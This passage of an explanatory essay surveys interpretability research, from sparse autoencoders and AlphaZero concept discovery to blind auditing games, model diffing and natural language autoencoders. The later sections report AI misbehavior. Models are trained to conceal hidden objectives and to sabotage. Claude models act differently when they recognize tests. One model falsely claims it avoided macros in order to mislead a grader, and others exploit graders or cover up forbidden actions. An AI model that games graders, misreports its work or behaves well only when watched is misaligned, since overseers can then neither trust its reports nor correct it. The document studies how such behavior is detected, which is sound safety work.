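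The study he ranked highest, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It picks moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

The researchers did not use an SAE, but they also looked for concepts without naming them first. They took a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen and compared it with lines it had considered and rejected. Assuming that some concept explained the choice, they looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that satisfied

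*v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ is the activation for a position in the chosen line and *z*⁻ is the one for a position in a rejected line. For plans that avoid something, the inequality goes the other way. Among the directions that fit, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most of its entries at zero.

This produced many directions that represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, since those were more likely to involve ideas it had learned late in training. They then tested whether a weaker version of the network could learn each concept from example positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Finally, they checked whether each remaining direction was easier to build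 from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than on top-level human games, which removed 27.1% of those left.

Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
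| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square straight away. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. That pawn move weakened Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

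Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, and the fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. The researchers also didn't compare these grandmasters with others who studied random AlphaZero positions, although they did make that comparison for the network they taught. Some of the improvement could have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. People had already learned parts of that style, such as pushing pawns at the edges of the board, by studying its games.

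Still, this is better evidence of discovery than anything in the SAE work up to then. These particular concepts hadn't been proposed before the search, and strong players found some of them new. Even after the search, nobody could state them very precisely. Schut and colleagues explained them through examples and links to known concepts such as space and king safety, and the grandmasters had to work out the rest.

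### DeepMind's negative results

Around the time of Casper's ranking, Nanda posted a public forecasting question about whether SAEs or similar methods would beat other techniques on a practical task within the next year. Forecasters put the chance at 63%, which Casper thought was too low. In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported on a task where SAEs had been outperformed.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with linear probes as ways to detect harmful requests from users. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations using labeled examples. The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. They then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply) that the detectors had not seen. The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage here, because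 a detector built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. A detector with about 20 features did, but it performed distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also lost relevant information, since a linear probe using their reconstructions scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one using the original activations.

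This, together with other groups' negative results, led the team to give basic SAE research lower priority. The researchers thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not consider them useless.

The team's one success with sparse autoencoders was discovering a flaw in its own dataset. Among the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one seemed to respond to question marks. Some of the harmless prompts were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team fixed this and other flaws before the main comparison, and the fixes also helped the linear probe.

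Nobody had suspected the question marks, although they were a flaw in the dataset and not a behavior of the model. Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would have noticed the flaw with linear probes alone. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such flaws about as well without SAEs. One way is to run a linear probe on a large body of ordinary text and read the passages that activate it most.

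### The argument over discovery

The harmful-intent test began with a concept that people had already defined, so it could not show how well SAEs find unexpected ones. In an exchange on X about the results, Tom McGrath, one of the researchers on the AlphaZero study, said he was excited about unsupervised methods because he saw them as the only way to learn something new. Nanda answered that the early hopes for SAEs had been much larger. People had hoped SAEs would find unknown problems, represent concepts crisply and break a model down completely. His team had tested the other hopes, and finding unknown problems "remains promising but is a weaker claim alone". Most of the good applications he had seen were in discovery and generating hypotheses, but he was unsure whether that should be the field's central focus.

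Sam Marks, a lead author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected to both the test and the emphasis on discovery. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better detectors, so the experiment was more informative about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs. He guessed that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value came from finding problems nobody had anticipated.

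Marks saw more value in overseeing a model's reasoning when no data can isolate the part that matters. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it thinks its human supervisor believes, and examples alone can't separate the two if they always match in the available data. He thought the impressive part of his own gender study was removing a known cue without labeled data. On whether interpretability was useful for discovering such a cue, he wrote, "I'm not sure that it is."

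He also listed simpler methods that had done well on tasks where SAEs first looked impressive. Searching training data by meaning worked well in an audit he had helped run, and deleting gendered words worked well on the job classifier. The second result made him less confident that his method would work on harder cases, though he still thought the argument for it was sound. A commenter doubted that such cases would come up often in practice if people put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability.

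A few months later, Peng and colleagues took the other side, arguing that SAEs had mostly failed at tasks where a person supplies the concept, such as detecting it or making a model express it, but had succeeded at tasks where the goal is to find the concept. In their main example, researchers want to know what makes people click on news headlines. They train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, pick the features that best predict clicks, and have a language model label those features. Each label is a hypothesis, for instance that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. In tests by Movva and colleagues, this method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model for ideas or using older methods based on topics and word sequences, and human raters rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

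An unreliable feature is less of a problem in this approach than when SAEs are used as detectors. Once researchers have drawn a hypothesis from a feature, they can label the headlines directly and test it without the SAE.

But by "unknown," Peng and colleagues mean only that the researcher doesn't know which concept will answer the question. The researcher has already asked the question and chosen what to predict. Another of their examples is a study of how a model writes rhyming couplets. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ends with that word, which suggested that the model plans its rhymes ahead. This was an unexpected mechanism behind a behavior everyone could see. In the headline tests, sparse autoencoders did better than a language model at explaining a dataset, which is a different task from finding faults in a model.

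Some of the other studies they cite come closer to unsuspected behavior. One used an SAE to identify features that distinguish the outputs of two versions of OLMo 2, and found that the larger version was better at archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Another looked for features that predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and found that people often preferred toxic ones. Probably nobody would have thought to check the spellings. But both studies used the SAE to sort through text, and neither finding explains what happens inside a model.

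## Blind audits and unsuspected behavior in language models

An auditing game is a blind test in which investigators look for a behavior planted in a language model. They usually know only that something is wrong with the model, whereas entrants in the trojan competition knew which wrong answer each trigger caused.

### A hidden objective

The audit Marks helped run in 2025 was a game of this kind. The target was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, trained to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a second network that grades a model's answers during training, so biased grading can train unwanted behavior into the model.

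*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers planted this objective. They first trained the model on text that included documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. An investigator might soon notice one of these habits, but the aim was to find the objective behind all of them.

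*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it. But the training data included the documents about the fictional study, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say earlier successes at this task depended on access to that data.

The usefulness of SAEs also depended on their training data. In the project behind Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the game in place of people. They could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the first SAE had worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. Such a search might miss a fault that nobody planted, because there may be no document describing it.

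### Internal tools against ordinary questioning

Another agent from the same Anthropic project uses no internal tools and instead holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent caught all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This test was easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

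Sheshadri and colleagues made the largest comparison of tools. They chose 14 behaviors, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and cheating on impossible programming problems. They trained each behavior into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. They trained half of the models on conversations that showed the behavior and half on documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit the behavior. Before this second round of training, the models trained on documents admitted their behavior on about 51% of test prompts. After the tougher of the two methods, they did so on about 2%.

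The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behavior. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

Some of the tools were black-box, using only the model's inputs and outputs. Prefilling let the agent write the first words of the model's answer. User sampling made the model write the user's next message, and text completion made it continue plain text outside any conversation. In "scaffolded" versions of these tools, a helper model wrote many different prompts and the agent read all the results.

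The internal tools included SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens turns activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words, and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The other two internal tools used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change what it does.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Type | Success rate |
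|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

The internal tools did best on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. On these, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while scaffolded text completion reached 86.6%. On models with the tougher training, the agent did slightly worse with the internal tools than with chat alone. No tool helped much with the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the tougher training.

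SAEs did help the agent find one planted behavior, a bias against AI regulation. In one version of this model, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With an SAE, it saw features related to regulation, asked about the subject, and found the bias in 8 runs. It found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no internal tool helped the agent find this. User sampling helped because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

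The agents often missed the behavior even when they had a useful clue. On a model that cheated at programming, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. They also misread black-box evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one, much as Casper had argued in 2023. They think more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

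### Comparing two versions of a model

If developers still have the model from before a round of training, they can look for what the training changed. Researchers call this model diffing. A simple version works like this:

1. Run both versions on the same texts.
2. At the same layer and position, subtract the old model's activation from the new one's. If the old activation is (2, 1, 0) and the new one is (3, 1, 3), the difference is (1, 0, 3).
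3. Average the differences over many texts. If two more texts give (−1, 2, 3) and (0, −2, 3), the average is (0, 0, 3). Changes that vary from text to text cancel out, and a consistent change remains.
4. Interpret the average. For example, researchers can check which words it makes more likely, or add a large amount of it to the model's activations and read what the model writes.
5. Test the resulting guess by prompting the new model.

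Nobody has to propose a behavior before the fourth step. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues gave an AI agent this kind of comparison. The agent inferred the subject of the extra training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This is one of the few direct tests in which an internal method outperformed a black-box one.

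Results from auditing games may not carry over to natural faults. Minder and colleagues found that training on one narrow subject changes a small set of representations that people can interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this could make their 56 models easier to audit than a model whose faults developed gradually during ordinary training. The objection also applies to black-box tools, since a model trained on documents about its own behavior may repeat them when asked to complete text. Auditing games therefore probably overstate how well both interpretability and black-box tools would find natural faults, and the gap between the two could be different for those faults.

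### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. An NLA resembles an SAE, but it describes each activation in ordinary text instead of a list of features. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to reproduce the activation. The basic training reward for the verbalizer is

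reward = −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *h* is the activation and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. This is the squared error from SAE training with a minus sign, so the highest possible reward is 0. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This reward does not require the text to be true, or even readable. To make it readable, the team first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be processing at the end of a passage. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much these guesses matter, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. An NLA that started from entirely implausible guesses learned to reconstruct almost as well as an ordinary one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the text is true.

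Ordinary NLAs also produce many false statements. One NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records included the name of a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and that statements repeated at neighboring positions were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. The team could measure that rate only for statements about the input, which anyone can check against the passage, while statements about the model's reasoning need other evidence.

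Editing the text can provide some. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the NLA text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both texts into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

The team also returned to the hidden objective in Haiku 3.5, using agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to investigate it. This time the team trained neither the NLA nor the SAE on the invented documents. Agents with an NLA could still find the objective without seeing any training data, which the team had not reliably observed with earlier tools. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA text described this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes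 but none for the bias behind it. SAEs did not reliably help the agents.

This is the best result for an internal tool in an auditing game, but it has limits. The NLA began as a copy of the target, so it already contained some information about the fictional study. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about individual habits but not about reward-model bias. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did well without an NLA and no better with one. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found, and mostly helped them connect a habit they had already seen to its cause.

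NLAs also take too much compute for a broad search. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens of text, so covering every position is impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and investigators have to choose where to look. The J-lens takes less compute and lists words for the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It is a single linear map at each layer, so it has less capacity to introduce false information than a language model writing freely.

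NLAs are not really mechanistic interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer a black box, and it describes what an activation contains without showing how the model computed it.

### When nobody planted anything

In most investigations of models with no planted behavior, researchers noticed something odd first and then examined the model's internals to find the cause. For example, OpenAI's 2025 work on "persona features" used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. The work found new features, but researchers already knew about the misbehavior and began the study because of it.

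Anthropic's investigations of Opus 4.6 before its release also began with a behavior researchers had already seen. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA text referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched, often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the data. The team could not easily have thought to ask about the user's language, so the NLA supplied a hypothesis as well as a test. However, the hypothesis only concerned the cause of a known behavior.

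Automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one example, the researchers asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool for running code, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. A separate method, which traces the influence of SAE features on an answer, supported this explanation.

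Evaluation awareness is a harder case, because a model may recognize a test without writing anything about it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the measured rate of misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly fell to 0% in Anthropic's tests. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's interpretability team then subtracted a direction linked to evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The method revealed misbehavior that the tests had missed, but of a kind the tests were designed to find.

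Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. They found signs of it in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, no transcript mentioned it openly. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4% (2 of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations. When the team rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11 evaluations tried. This is good evidence that the NLAs detect something real, although they missed some of the awareness that Opus 4.6 openly expressed in a test about blackmail. The researchers already knew that models could recognize tests, so the new finding was how often Opus 4.6 did so without saying it.

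The closest case to an unsuspected behavior comes from Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to write a script without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. NLA text described the false line as a way to mislead a grader, a motive the model had not stated in anything it wrote. A careful reader of the script could have noticed both the macro and the false line, so the NLA added only the apparent motive.

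Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not separately confirm that motive, but they studied a simpler version in Opus 4.6. They asked the model for an odd number and included a hidden instruction saying that even numbers would be rewarded. The model almost always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. When they edited the NLA text to describe a penalty and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions, it gave odd numbers more often than after random steering. But the original effect depended on small details of the setup and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

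Anthropic had already seen awareness of graders in Mythos Preview when the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported how common the problem was. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor, the system card reported hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in the coding environments where cheating the grader was most likely, and active exploitation of the grader in 6%. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, such as how often it hedged or stressed its own transparency, but not the code.

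Black-box methods have also found strange behavior that nobody planted. The Claude 4 system card describes a "spiritual bliss" state in which conversations drift into spiritual themes. Anthropic reports that its conversation agent found this state by talking to the model, without access to its activations.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work and toward research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team's two main applications are monitoring models for misalignment that they do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

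One reason is that what models write may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, the black-box tools that performed best in AuditBench could lose some of their advantage.

Another reason is the growing number of incidents that need explaining. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions. Each of these investigations begins with a behavior someone has already noticed. Monitoring has a better chance of catching something new, because it runs before anyone has reported a problem. Lindsey writes that the decline of black-box monitoring makes it more urgent to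 improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.
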